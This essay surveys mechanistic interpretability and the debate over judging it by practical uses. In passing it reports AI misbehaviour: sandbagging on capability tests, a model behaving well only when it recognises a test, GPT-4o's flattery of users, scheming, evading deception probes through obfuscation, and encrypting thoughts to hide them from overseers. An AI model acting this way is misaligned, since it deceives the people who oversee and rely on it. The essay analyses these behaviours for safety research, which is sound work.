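# Practical Uses of Mechanistic Interpretability, and Whether the Research Should Be Judged by Them

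## What mechanistic interpretability is and what it is supposed to be good for

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of artificial intelligence research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internals. A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Developers design a training process that sets the numbers used in this arithmetic, called weights, instead of writing the rules themselves. A network may have billions of weights. It can work well without anyone knowing what they do, and in almost all cases nobody knows.

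The field grew out of older kinds of interpretability research. Some researchers built models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Others looked for the reasons behind a single decision, such as which parts of a photograph influenced a classifier. Mechanistic researchers study how a network solves a whole class of problems. For example, one small network learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. It used a method based on Fourier transforms instead of adding and carrying as a person would, and researchers recognised the method only afterwards.

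*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from many of the field's groups, defines understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal. This definition makes understanding hard to separate from use. Researchers still disagree about whether the work must be shown to help with problems outside interpretability, such as catching a hidden goal or monitoring for misuse, or whether understanding is a sufficient aim.

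### Activations, features and circuits

The weights stay fixed once training ends, but a network also computes new numbers, called activations, for every input. Each layer produces a list of activations and passes it to the next. A language model produces such a list for every token, which is a word or a fragment of one. For example, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at the AI laboratory Google DeepMind recorded the activations at layer 20 of the language model Gemma 2 9B while it processed users' requests.

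A feature is a pattern in the activations that stands for a recognisable concept. Networks that sort photographs reliably contain a detector for dog heads, to take an example from Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*. It would be convenient if each feature had a neuron to itself (a neuron being, roughly, one entry in the list of activations), but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network can represent more features than it has neurons as long as few of them are active at once. A feature is then a direction that runs across many neurons, and the activations at one point in the network are approximately a sum:

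*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Here *x* is the list of activations, each *d* is the direction of one feature, and each *f* is the strength of that feature on the current input. That strength is zero for nearly all features. This description is idealised. Sharkey and colleagues accept that some concepts fit it, but cite evidence that others do not in some models.

A circuit is a set of connected internal parts that together carry out one behaviour. In the photograph case, detectors for a snout, fur and eyes sit in the layers just before the dog-head detector. These detectors and the weights connecting them to the dog-head detector form a circuit for recognising dog heads. To find a circuit in a language model, researchers usually pick a narrow task and treat the network as a graph of parts and connections. They then replace one part's activations with its activations on a different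 input, a technique called activation patching, and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they count the part as belonging to the circuit, guess at its role and test the guess with further experiments. Researchers chose most of the tasks so far because they were simple and easy to study, so the published circuits make explaining an arbitrary behaviour look easier than it is.

### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

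A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. In its most common form, it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Smith and colleagues trained probes of this kind to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using examples of harmful and harmless requests.

Probes detect only what somebody thought to look for. They also pick up correlations, so a probe may succeed by using information that the network itself never uses. For example, a probe trained on the layer just before a dog-head detector will seem to find such a detector there, because snout, fur and eyes together predict a dog head very well. Olah takes this as a reason to build an understanding of the network from small parts whose workings researchers can check.

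A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They can make one by running the model on two prompts that differ in a single respect and taking the difference between the two sets of activations. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Anthropic used a steering vector on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model often recognised safety tests as tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for awareness of being tested, some misbehaviour reappeared.

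A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that learns to rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list, so researchers need not choose a concept beforehand. The goal is to recover the strengths and directions in the sum above from the activations alone. An encoder turns the activations into strengths, and a decoder, which holds the directions, rebuilds the activations from those strengths. The network is trained to rebuild the activations accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero. Researchers then look at the inputs that make a given feature active and try to name it. In a project supervised by members of the Google DeepMind team, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando came across features that seemed to separate the people and things a language model had facts about from those it did not.

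The lists can be very long (one for GPT-4 had 16 million entries), and the rebuilding is never exact. Researchers disagree about whether the entries correspond to anything the network uses, and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* is one of several recent papers that question this.

### Which work counts as interpretability

The name "interpretability" doesn't quite fit probes and steering vectors, because a person can use either without explaining anything. An appendix to Google DeepMind's paper defines "mechanistic" work as work on a model's internals, and "interpretability" as work that aims to understand or explain behaviour. Work can meet both definitions, either one alone, or neither. White-box methods use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs, including any reasoning it writes before answering.

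| | Understanding or explaining | Other uses |
|---|---|---|
| White-box methods | Mechanistic interpretability, e.g. working out a circuit | "Model internals", e.g. steering, or monitoring with probes |
| Black-box methods | Black-box interpretability, e.g. reading the model's written reasoning | Standard machine learning, e.g. training for better outputs |

Another black-box method for understanding a model is the prefill attack. The researcher writes the opening words of the model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue.

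The Google DeepMind team used to do only research that was both mechanistic and about interpretability. It now does research that is either one, which excludes only standard machine learning. The team admits that this broader work is no longer mechanistic interpretability in the classic sense, but considers the name unimportant.

The name matters a good deal for judging the field's record, though. Google DeepMind classes the steering of Sonnet 4.5 as "model internals" because the vector was used to control the model and explained little about it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability-oriented work as anything that aims to explain or analyse a model, and lists the analysis of activations in Anthropic's audit of Claude among the field's practical successes. Someone who counts only the upper left cell of the table will find fewer successes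 than someone who counts three cells, even if they agree about every experiment.

Sparse autoencoders raise a similar question within the upper left cell. They describe activations without showing how the weights produce them. The Google DeepMind team declines to call them reverse engineering for this reason, and because it considers their errors too large.

### The claimed uses

Most of the practical uses that researchers claim for the field fall into eight categories, and each would inform a decision someone has to make.

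| Claimed use | Decision it would inform | Who would take it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for misuse | Whether to answer a request, block it or send it for review | The company that runs the model, through its safety staff and deployment engineers |
| Auditing before release | Whether to release a model, restrict it or train it further | The developer's management, on advice from internal or outside auditors |
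| Changing behaviour | Whether to correct a fault inside the model instead of retraining it, and where | Developers |
| Removing knowledge | What to delete from a model, and whether the deletion has worked | Developers, and regulators where the law protects the data |
| Removing spurious cues | Which training examples to drop, or which concepts to keep a model from relying on | Developers who prepare the data and run the training |
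| Drawing new knowledge from models | Which hypothesis to test or which idea to study | Scientists and other experts in the subject |
| Helping users decide when to trust an output | Whether to accept an answer, override it or pass the case on | Users such as doctors, and engineers who set the rules for passing cases on |
| Designing better models | Which architecture or training method to try next | Researchers and developers |

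Monitoring and auditing are both meant to catch problems that tests of outputs may miss. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A monitor runs while customers use the model, as content moderation does today, and it can flag a problem without showing what caused it. One proposed monitor, called mechanistic anomaly detection, would raise an alarm whenever the model produced an action through an unusual internal process, even if nobody understood that process.

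An audit can use slower methods, and some researchers hope it can achieve much more. Olah would like to establish claims such as "a model will never lie". Such a claim covers every possible input, whereas machine learning usually deals in averages over a given range of inputs. An auditor with a complete list of a network's features might be able to do this by checking that none of them would produce lying. Olah calls this idea vague and highly speculative.

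Developers can change a model by steering its activations while it runs or by editing its weights. Both methods avoid retraining, which is expensive and may introduce new faults. A special case is unlearning, which means removing knowledge such as private data, copyrighted text or information that would help someone make a biological weapon. It is difficult to do this without damaging what the model knows about related subjects.

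A spurious cue is a detail that accompanies the right answers in the training data without being the reason for them. Developers can usually deal with such cues by filtering or rebalancing the data. In another project supervised by the Google DeepMind team, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang studied the case where every training example contains the cue, so filtering doesn't help. After several failed attempts, they settled on a method that leaves the data unchanged. They found the directions in the model's activations that correspond to the unwanted concept and removed them during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data.

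In the remaining uses, people learn something from a model. "Microscope AI" means training a network on a body of data and then examining the network to see which patterns it found. The best-known example comes from chess, where researchers extracted new concepts from the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters. Another use, which meets a more immediate need, is helping people judge whether to trust a model's output. A radiologist wants to know whether a suggested diagnosis rests on clinically relevant signs, which a list of influential pixels does not show. Activation patching may show that a clinical prediction relies too heavily on a patient's demographic details, and an engineer's system could hand a question to another method when the activations show signs of uncertainty.

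Orgad and colleagues use induction heads as an example of how interpretability can inform model design. These small circuits find an earlier occurrence of the current word in the text and predict that whatever followed it before will follow it again. This helps language models pick up a pattern from the prompt alone. State-space models, an older family of architectures, had no equivalent, and Orgad and colleagues say the discovery of induction heads directly influenced Mamba, a newer design in that family.

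These uses demand very different amounts of understanding. A probe for harmful requests or a steering vector can work even if the rest of the network is not understood. A proof that a model will never lie would require a nearly full account of the network across every kind of input. Ambitious interpretability seeks complete or near-complete understanding to support uses like such a proof. Pragmatic interpretability starts from a practical goal, uses the simplest method that works, and checks its progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal about future ones.

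### A short chronology

Complaints about the practical value of interpretability are older than sparse autoencoders and most of the other methods now in dispute.

- 2017: Doshi-Velez and Kim warn, in Orgad and colleagues' summary, that without clear criteria researchers may favour methods that appeal to intuition over methods of practical value.
- 2020: Krishnan publishes a critique that Orgad and colleagues cite for the view that the work has had little practical effect.
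- 2023: Stephen Casper argues, from an engineer's standpoint, that weak evaluation is holding back the development of practical tools.
- March 2025: Smith and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's interpretability team is cutting back its research on sparse autoencoders after disappointing results on a practical task.
- December 2025: Google DeepMind's team announces that it has given up complete reverse engineering as its goal and adopted the pragmatic approach.
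- May 2026: Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by its actionability, the extent to which an insight leads to decisions or interventions outside the field.

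## The argument that a practical use is the best proof of understanding

Researchers who want to judge interpretability by its uses make three separate arguments. Maya Krishnan argues that people who ask for an interpretable model often want something further, such as a fair or safe model, and should compare all the ways of getting it. Sam Marks, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, argues that an apparent discovery about a network may be false or trivial, and that solving a hard problem with it is evidence that it is neither. Other critics argue that the field has a poor track record. A person can accept any one of these arguments without the others. For instance, someone could agree with Marks and still think the field has done well so far.

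### Interpretability as a means to an end

Krishnan's 2020 critique addresses the common complaint that machine-learning models are black boxes. She argues that in many cases the person complaining has a further goal, and an interpretation is only one way to reach it. People who treat the lack of an interpretation as the problem therefore rule out other solutions before considering them. She recommends stating the goal wherever possible. For example, a bank that asks for an interpretable loan model may need to know that the model doesn't reject people because of their race. The bank might be able to establish that by comparing the model's decisions across groups of applicants, without explaining the model.

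Stephen Casper took up this argument in 2023 with a parable based on a real failure in 2015, when a Google photo app labelled pictures of Black people as gorillas. Casper imagines two researchers who want to fix it. Alice studies the model's neurons and weights and publishes a detailed hypothesis, with five kinds of evidence. When a colleague edits the model as her hypothesis suggests, it starts classifying many gorillas as humans. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he looks at the training data and notices that it contains hardly any Black people. Retraining on more representative data mostly solves the problem. Casper concludes that, for an engineer, interpretability tools are interchangeable with any other way of describing or debugging a model and should be judged by the same standard.

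Casper's parable illustrates the argument but does not support it, because he chose the outcome. Google's actual remedy, at least as of 2018, was to stop the app from labelling anything as a gorilla. This met the goal of preventing the insult, but not the goal of recognising people and animals correctly. Krishnan's method therefore depends on describing the goal well, because a careless description will favour superficial fixes.

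The method also needs a goal that people can test. Researchers can test the detection of harmful requests by collecting examples and counting the errors. Detecting a model that behaves well only when there are signs that it is being watched is much harder to test, since nobody has a collection of such models that arose naturally. Some researchers think this problem makes mechanistic work especially important, because a model's behaviour alone may not reveal the deception. Casper replies that AI can cause immense harm in many ways that involve no deception, and that other methods could also help with deception. His reply seems right, but it doesn't provide a way to test whether a method can detect such models.

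Another difficulty is that a new method may need time before it can compete with others. Early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every respect, as one of Casper's readers pointed out, and a strict comparison would have ended their development. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), a dialogue with Neel Nanda and Buck Shlegeris, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accepts what he calls "industrial policy" for the field, or support for work that cannot yet compete with other methods. He still wants researchers to make the comparison, because it is what counts in the end. On this view, Krishnan's argument sets the standard a method must eventually meet but leaves open how long it may take.

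### Illusory and unimportant insights

Marks set out his argument in a talk in August 2024. He worries that a claimed insight into a network may be illusory, meaning that it looks convincing but doesn't describe what the network does, or that it may be true but unimportant. As an example of a correct finding that nobody could use, he imagines a researcher discovering that, because of a rare numerical fault, GPT-2 represents the phrase "tough luck" with a list of numbers 1.00001 times too large.

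An insight can also be true but unimportant because the goal is so far away. Some neuroscientists have long hoped that their field would lead to a reliable truth serum. As far as Marks knows, no drug based on neuroscience yet works better than alcohol. An outsider cannot tell whether the field is a few discoveries away from a reliable truth serum or much further.

Marks proposes that researchers use their insights to solve downstream tasks, whose goals can be stated without mentioning interpretability. An example is making a model more honest, as opposed to finding the circuit for a behaviour. Marks also requires the method to beat the best alternative that has the same resources. Someone who makes a model more honest by changing its activations should compare the result with telling the model to be honest, showing it examples of honesty in the prompt, and fine-tuning it on those examples.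 Marks reasons that an illusory insight should fail when used, and that an insight that solves a problem is more likely to matter.

His favourite example of an illusion comes from saliency maps, which are pictures that highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind measures how much the classifier's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. This is the gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*, where *S* is the score for a class and *x* is the image. Other kinds modify this calculation. Guided backpropagation, for example, sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. The results can look very persuasive. A map of a bird might pick out its outline, eye and beak.

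In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down, and compared the new maps with the originals. In another, they trained a network to memorise shuffled labels. It matched more than 95% of those labels on the training images but did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned about the images should look quite different after either change.

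Guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same maps however many layers the researchers randomised. The maps from the plain gradient and a method called GradCAM changed, so those two methods passed the test. Two other methods gave mixed results. The bird remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of positive and negative values stopped matching the original almost at once. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model. Its pictures closely resembled some of the saliency maps.

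Only two of the methods failed outright, though people often retell this result more broadly, and Marks presents it as a finding about saliency maps in general. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that even those failures depend on the images used. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, the maps highlighted the right object and looked different from those of a random network. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. Marks adds that, after his talk, Martin Wattenberg told him of researchers who had used saliency maps to discover that some of their images had the labels written inside them. Marks had not looked into the story, but if it is true, the maps solved a practical problem.

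The case also supports a slightly different conclusion from the one Marks draws, because Adebayo and colleagues exposed the illusion with a control experiment, without any downstream task. Researchers might therefore simply run more controls. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes a similar argument. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found areas of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper cites similar results for neural networks with random weights, on which probes, sparse autoencoders and methods for finding circuits have all produced plausible explanations. In its own small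 demonstration, a simple probe detected whether a film review was positive or negative from the activations of an untrained language model.

As a remedy, it proposes running every analysis on a comparison network as well, such as one with the same architecture and random weights, and counting only the difference as a finding. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. The test takes few resources, and researchers can run it before anyone has thought of a use for the result.

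Marks answers that researchers mostly invented their controls after an illusion had already misled them, so a new type of claim will lack the right control for a while. A downstream task doesn't require anyone to guess in advance how an insight might be wrong. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly supports this answer by calling the comparison with random networks a low bar. Large networks often contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce a behaviour, so incompatible explanations can fit equally well, and comparison with a random network can't show which is correct. A downstream task can help to choose between them, but only if the explanations would lead people to act differently.

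A method can also solve a task without providing understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that comparison with black-box baselines rewards any method that improves the score, whether or not it explains anything. For example, a steering vector may improve a model's honesty score even though the researchers who made the vector don't know why it works. This is a fair limit on Marks's argument. Beating the baselines shows that a method has found something real in the network, but the explanation that comes with it may still be wrong.

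Marks's own research shows that a practical success can be less impressive than it first appears. He and his colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from short biographies, using examples in which profession and gender were correlated. Their method, SHIFT, found internal units that seemed to respond to gender and switched them off. It did better than the only reasonable alternative they could think of. Marks later learned that deleting the gendered words from the biographies before training works about as well. He now worries that SHIFT may be an elaborate way of deleting words, and he wants to see a task where it succeeds and deletion fails.

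### How much one success or failure shows

A calculation with invented numbers makes the role of the baseline clearer. Suppose that 30% of claimed insights are real. Suppose also that a method based on a real insight beats the best baseline 40% of the time, while one based on an illusory insight does so only 5% of the time, by luck or for some unrelated reason. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that the insight is real after a success:

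0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.12 / 0.155 ≈ 77%

After a failure it is:

0.30 × 0.60 / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.845 ≈ 21%

Now suppose that the baseline is weak, so that methods based on illusory insights beat it 30% of the time.

| Invented case | Real insight wins | Illusory insight wins | Probability that it is real after a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
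| Strong baseline | 40% | 5% | 77% | 21% |
| Weak baseline | 40% | 30% | 36% | 27% |

A success against a strong baseline more than doubles the probability that the insight is real. A failure lowers it by only nine percentage points, because most methods based on real insights also fail; understanding something doesn't guarantee the best tool for a particular job. Neither result is strong evidence when the baseline is weak. Methods based on real insights would probably also win more often against a weak baseline, but even if they won 60% of the time, a success would raise the probability only to 46%.

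The example also shows the danger of trying many tasks and reporting one. If a researcher tries ten independent tasks against a strong baseline, an illusory insight has a 40% chance of winning at least once by luck. A reader who hears only that the method won somewhere should put the probability that the insight is real at about 51%, not 77%. Downstream tasks are as open to this problem as the salmon's brain scan was.

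Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind made a related claim in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He favoured downstream tasks because people who don't understand what is going on will fail at them, which "keeps you honest". They probably will fail, but on the invented numbers most people who do understand will fail too. Repeated failures are more informative. If a method fails on five independent tasks against strong baselines, the probability that its insight is real falls from 30% to about 4%. Critics who argue from the track record believe the field has had enough failures of this kind.

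### The track record

Segerie's post raises many objections to Nanda's list of twenty possible benefits of interpretability. He argues that whatever someone wants to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. His examples in 2023 included that companies checked their models by testing their behavior, and that interpretability had played no part in finding the jailbreaks for GPT models, which are prompts that get round a model's safety training. He also cited Casper's observation that nobody was publicly known to have used an interpretability technique in a leading commercial model. He argued that even induction heads explained something researchers could already see by measuring the model's errors during training and asking it to copy random sequences.

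Some of these examples are out of date. Segerie cited a study of AlphaZero that had found only chess concepts people already knew, but the later work with grandmasters found new ones. He later reviewed his own post and wrote that some of its claims were now incorrect and that he had become more hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and steering-related methods. Google DeepMind's disappointing results in March 2025 weakened the case for sparse autoencoders.

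*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) updated the case to May of that year. It describes the returns on more than a decade of research as "roughly nonexistent" and reviews methods that caused excitement and then disappointed. Its examples include saliency maps and a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another dataset, where it responded to something else. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months tracing one ability in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, and found that their explanation worked less well when they slightly changed the format of the questions. The final example is sparse autoencoders, which did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

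Only the sparse autoencoder result compares an interpretability method with an alternative on a practical task. The other items mostly show that claims about networks were false or incomplete. They are good evidence for Marks's worry about illusions, but weaker evidence that the research has no uses. Hendrycks and Hiscott also promote an alternative, representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It looks for patterns across many neurons and uses them to control a model. This approach also works on a model's activations, so their criticism applies to explaining networks from their smallest parts but not to much other work on internals.

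They also give a theoretical reason to expect poor results. The weights of a leading model fill terabytes, but an explanation must be very short for a person to hold it in mind. Shortening it leaves out the rare cases, where the dangers often are.

Greenblatt raised a similar concern in the dialogue and tried to quantify it. Researchers can score an explanation of one part of a language model by replacing that part with a program that does only what the explanation describes, then measuring how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. A score of 0% means the program does no better than replacing the part's output with its average. Nanda's best example was a component of the small model GPT-2 that stops it from repeating words inappropriately. His students' explanation of it scored 77%, or between 30% and 40% on a more specific version.

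The scale makes these scores look better than they are. By this measure, the smallest GPT-2 already has most of GPT-4's ability, because most of predicting text is easy. An explanation of GPT-4 that scored 90% might cover only things a weak and harmless model can also do. By Greenblatt's rough calculation, which he had not double-checked, any score below about 98% would reduce GPT-4 to the level of GPT-3.5. He concluded that explanations might have to reach 99%. Nanda called this a compelling point but did not accept the threshold. He thought the differences relevant to safety might lie in a few crucial places, which researchers could explain without explaining everything.

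They did not resolve this disagreement, but they agreed that mechanistic interpretability was not useful for anything outside the field at the time. Nanda objected only to calling it very far from useful.

Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, gives the fullest reply to this scepticism. He argues that networks can be explained despite their complexity, since people built them and can inspect every part, and biologists are not discouraged by having to study systems they did not build. He also argues that the work has led to improvements. In 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for tracing a classifier's decisions to build the best image classifier of its time. The discovery of induction heads led to better state-space models, and research on register tokens, extra tokens that a vision model can use as working space, improved vision models. Potts adds that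 many other advances, such as better ways of representing word positions in language models, came from careful study of how networks behave, which he counts as interpretability even when it was informal.

The named examples are evidence against the claim that the returns are close to zero. The broader claim is less persuasive, because if every careful look at a network counts as interpretability, almost any progress in AI counts as a success for the field. The value of the examples also depends on the goal. Segerie also mentions the better architectures that came from induction heads, but he lists them among the harms because he wants AI capabilities to advance more slowly. Krishnan's advice to state the goal first would have helped both sides.

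Potts concedes most of the critics' case on safety. He gives the example of GPT-4o, which became extremely flattering towards its users in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit or an activation to find the cause. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he still had no success story for safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and would fund interpretability for the time when such tests stop working. His concession predates Anthropic's use of a steering vector on Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year.

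Potts also reminds discouraged researchers that people once thought neural networks were a dead end, and that number theory seemed irrelevant until modern encryption relied on it. This is some comfort, but he lists only fields that turned out to be useful. Many others looked just as unpromising and never became useful. The comparison is uninformative without knowing what share of neglected fields eventually became useful, and nobody in this debate offers a figure.

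### What the advocates do not claim

None of these arguments implies that every interpretability project must have an application. Marks wants more researchers, but not all, to build practical demonstrations. He also accepts toy problems, although he and Casper both distinguish these from more realistic tests. Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind leave room for exploratory work in their pragmatic approach, as do Orgad and colleagues in their proposal to judge research by its actionability.

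The harsher critics don't ask researchers to stop either. Hendrycks and Hiscott want fewer resources for mechanistic work and advise planning on the assumption that it will fail. Segerie thinks that some people should probably continue. Richard Ngo replied to Segerie's post that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, which is a central idea in the case for research driven by curiosity.

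Greenblatt partly accepts this. He thinks it is fine for many researchers not to worry about how their work will become useful, as long as somebody does. But he thinks a research approach should have either a task on which its results improve over time or a clear argument for why it will eventually be useful, and he is concerned about work that has neither.

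## The argument for seeking understanding without a use in view

When Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced its pragmatic approach in December 2025, several researchers answered that the field should keep trying to understand networks even when nobody has a use for the result. Some argued that nobody can foresee the applications of basic science. Others argued that understanding will carry over to future systems better than unexplained fixes will, or that practical signals may stop working once developers optimise against them. A final argument is that knowing how a machine thinks is valuable in itself. The other arguments rest on predictions that uses will come or will last longer, so only this one would still hold if the research were proven never to be useful.

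### Applications that nobody can foresee

David Bau, a computer scientist who runs an interpretability lab, answered in a workshop talk that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking around 1600. The glassmakers of Murano had learned to make flawless clear glass, which they ground into spectacles that let people with poor sight go on working. Bau calls this "pragmatic glassmaking" and is grateful for it, because he would be nearly blind without his glasses. In 1608 a Dutch spectacle-maker, Hans Lipperhey, applied for a patent on a spyglass. Galileo heard of the invention the next year, ground his own lenses from Murano glass and soon raised the magnification from threefold to twentyfold. He showed the Venetian senators ships far out at sea, and they doubled his salary. He then pointed the instrument at the sky, where it had no obvious practical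 use, and discovered moons around Jupiter.

A reader called Davi objected that Bau's essay made Galileo sound idly curious. Galileo had long been thinking about the great scientific questions of his time and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and edited the essay to say more about the dispute over whether the Earth goes round the Sun. On the corrected account, a researcher following Galileo's example needs no application in mind, but does need a question whose answer would settle something. Choosing a circuit because it is easy to find, as many researchers have done, doesn't meet that standard.

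The story is also odd evidence for unforeseen applications, since Bau names no practical use that came from the discovery of Jupiter's moons. The useful inventions in it, spectacles and the spyglass, came from craftsmen whose work Galileo depended on.

In a comment on Google DeepMind's post, Richard Ngo objected to its advice to start from an account of how the work will help and to prefer work that will help within about ten years. He thinks such reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how mechanics or evolution would change the world before they had invented the theory, and considering only plans they expected to work within ten years.

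Rohin Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from what Ngo had called "marginalist" approaches, or modest improvements, so anyone who thinks such improvements can succeed should generally favour them. Shah and Ngo could both be right about history, since most progress may be incremental even if the most important advances are not. The choice between approaches would then depend on how much of the total value comes from those few advances, which neither of them estimated.

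The rest of their exchange was mostly about risk. Ngo withdrew the word "marginalist" and said he wanted more "science-type" work, which might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and would let people know in advance whether a safety method works. He thinks engineering-type work reduces risk only with some luck and can easily do harm. Mechanistic interpretability is one of only about two areas of AI safety that seem robustly good to him. Shah thinks engineering-type work substantially reduces risk on average, and he pointed out that Ngo's "engineering" includes much of what most people call science. Someone who shares Shah's confidence in engineering has much less reason to wait for a fundamental breakthrough like Newton's.

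Another commenter objected to Ngo that open-ended curiosity also drove much of the progress in AI that safety researchers now worry about. If the benefits of basic research can't be foreseen, neither can its harms. Ngo answered that AI researchers in the field's first decades really were trying to understand cognition, and that the field put this aside when it turned to scaling up deep learning in pursuit of measurable performance.

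Interpretability research itself provides more direct evidence. According to Google DeepMind, the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Another project Lindsey supervised started from the question "What is the Assistant?" and continued for a month or two without a clear goal. The team eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the model's usual persona. This led to practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind accepts that this project might have made no progress if the team had looked for a practical task first.

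These cases support following curiosity for weeks or months, in a team with early access to the newest models. They are weaker evidence for research that might have no use for decades. Google DeepMind's researchers disagree among themselves about how much open-ended work the field needs. In their post, they accept that some people should do it but recommend time limits for most projects, because they think researchers already favour this work for its appeal.

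### Knowledge that outlasts today's models

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post that gives his personal view. He compares finding a bug with print statements, which display values as a program runs, to finding it with a debugger, a tool for inspecting the running program. Each print statement provides only a small clue, and the clues together may be misleading. A debugger can quickly reveal wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would have the same advantage over outside tests when several explanations fit a model's behaviour, as when a model may be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate.

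Gao's comparison to a debugger leaves out the main difficulty. A debugger is useful largely because people wrote the program and gave its parts meaningful names. Researchers can already inspect every weight and activation in a network they have access to, but they don't know what most of the numbers mean. The analogy describes what success would be like but doesn't show that it is possible.

Gao's other reason is that he expects artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, to look very different from current models. He compares making a model behave well by trial and error to changing settings in broken software until it happens to work. A developer who does this can't tell when the fix will fail. Knowing why a method works gives the developer a better chance of keeping it working, or at least of noticing that it is about to fail.

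In its post, the Google DeepMind team replies that anyone who expects AI to change so much should be less enthusiastic about nearly all experimental safety research. The team thinks the first dangerous systems, if they arrive soon, will probably resemble today's language models. It also thinks researchers can't easily tell which knowledge will transfer, and that much existing mechanistic work transfers badly. It makes an exception for topics such as superposition, which have stayed relevant for years and across several architectures.

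The Chinchilla study supports this caution. An explanation that holds less well when the questions are laid out differently is unlikely to hold for a different architecture. Gao could reasonably reply that the explanation was incomplete, but then the advantage he describes may appear only once an explanation is nearly complete. Until then, a circuit might generalize no better than a probe.

### Signals that stop working

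A commenter on Gao's post argued that many practical safety methods find a signal of bad behaviour and then optimise against it. For example, developers might train a model until a probe stops detecting deception. The training might make the model honest, or it might leave the deception in place and change the activations so that the probe no longer detects it, which is called obfuscation.

The commenter thinks developers can slow this down by using the signal only to choose between methods or models, without training on it directly. An invented example shows when this would work. Suppose a developer trains many versions of a model and 10% of them are deceptive. The probe catches nine in ten deceptive versions and never raises a false alarm. Among the versions that raise no alarm, the deceptive share is:

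0.10 × 0.10 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10) = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 1%

If 90% of the versions are deceptive, the share is:

0.90 × 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10) = 0.09 / 0.19 ≈ 47%

Using the probe to choose a version works well if most versions are honest to begin with, but badly if the training regularly produces deception, which is the case that worries people most. Training directly against the probe could be worse in either case, because it could make the kinds of deception that the probe misses more common than one in ten.

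The commenter suggests that deeper understanding might remain useful for longer because developers could find and correct the cause of a problem, and because a deeper explanation may be harder to evade even if they optimise against it. The second reason is an untested guess. Any measurement that developers derive from an explanation becomes another signal once they train on it, and a partial explanation has blind spots, as a probe does.

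Correcting the cause of a fault is a more convincing reason to seek understanding, because the explanation then informs a decision and never becomes a training target. But correcting the cause doesn't always require a full account of the network. In Casper's parable, Bob found the cause by looking at the training data.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), an announcement of research by Gao's team, raises a similar concern about the reasoning that models write before they answer. This reasoning currently seems informative about deception, but the company calls complete reliance on it brittle. Another commenter on Gao's post imagined a model that encrypts its thoughts so that an overseer can't read them. A complete account of the network would still help in principle, because the network would have to decrypt those thoughts to use them, but an incomplete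 account might miss the part that decrypts them.

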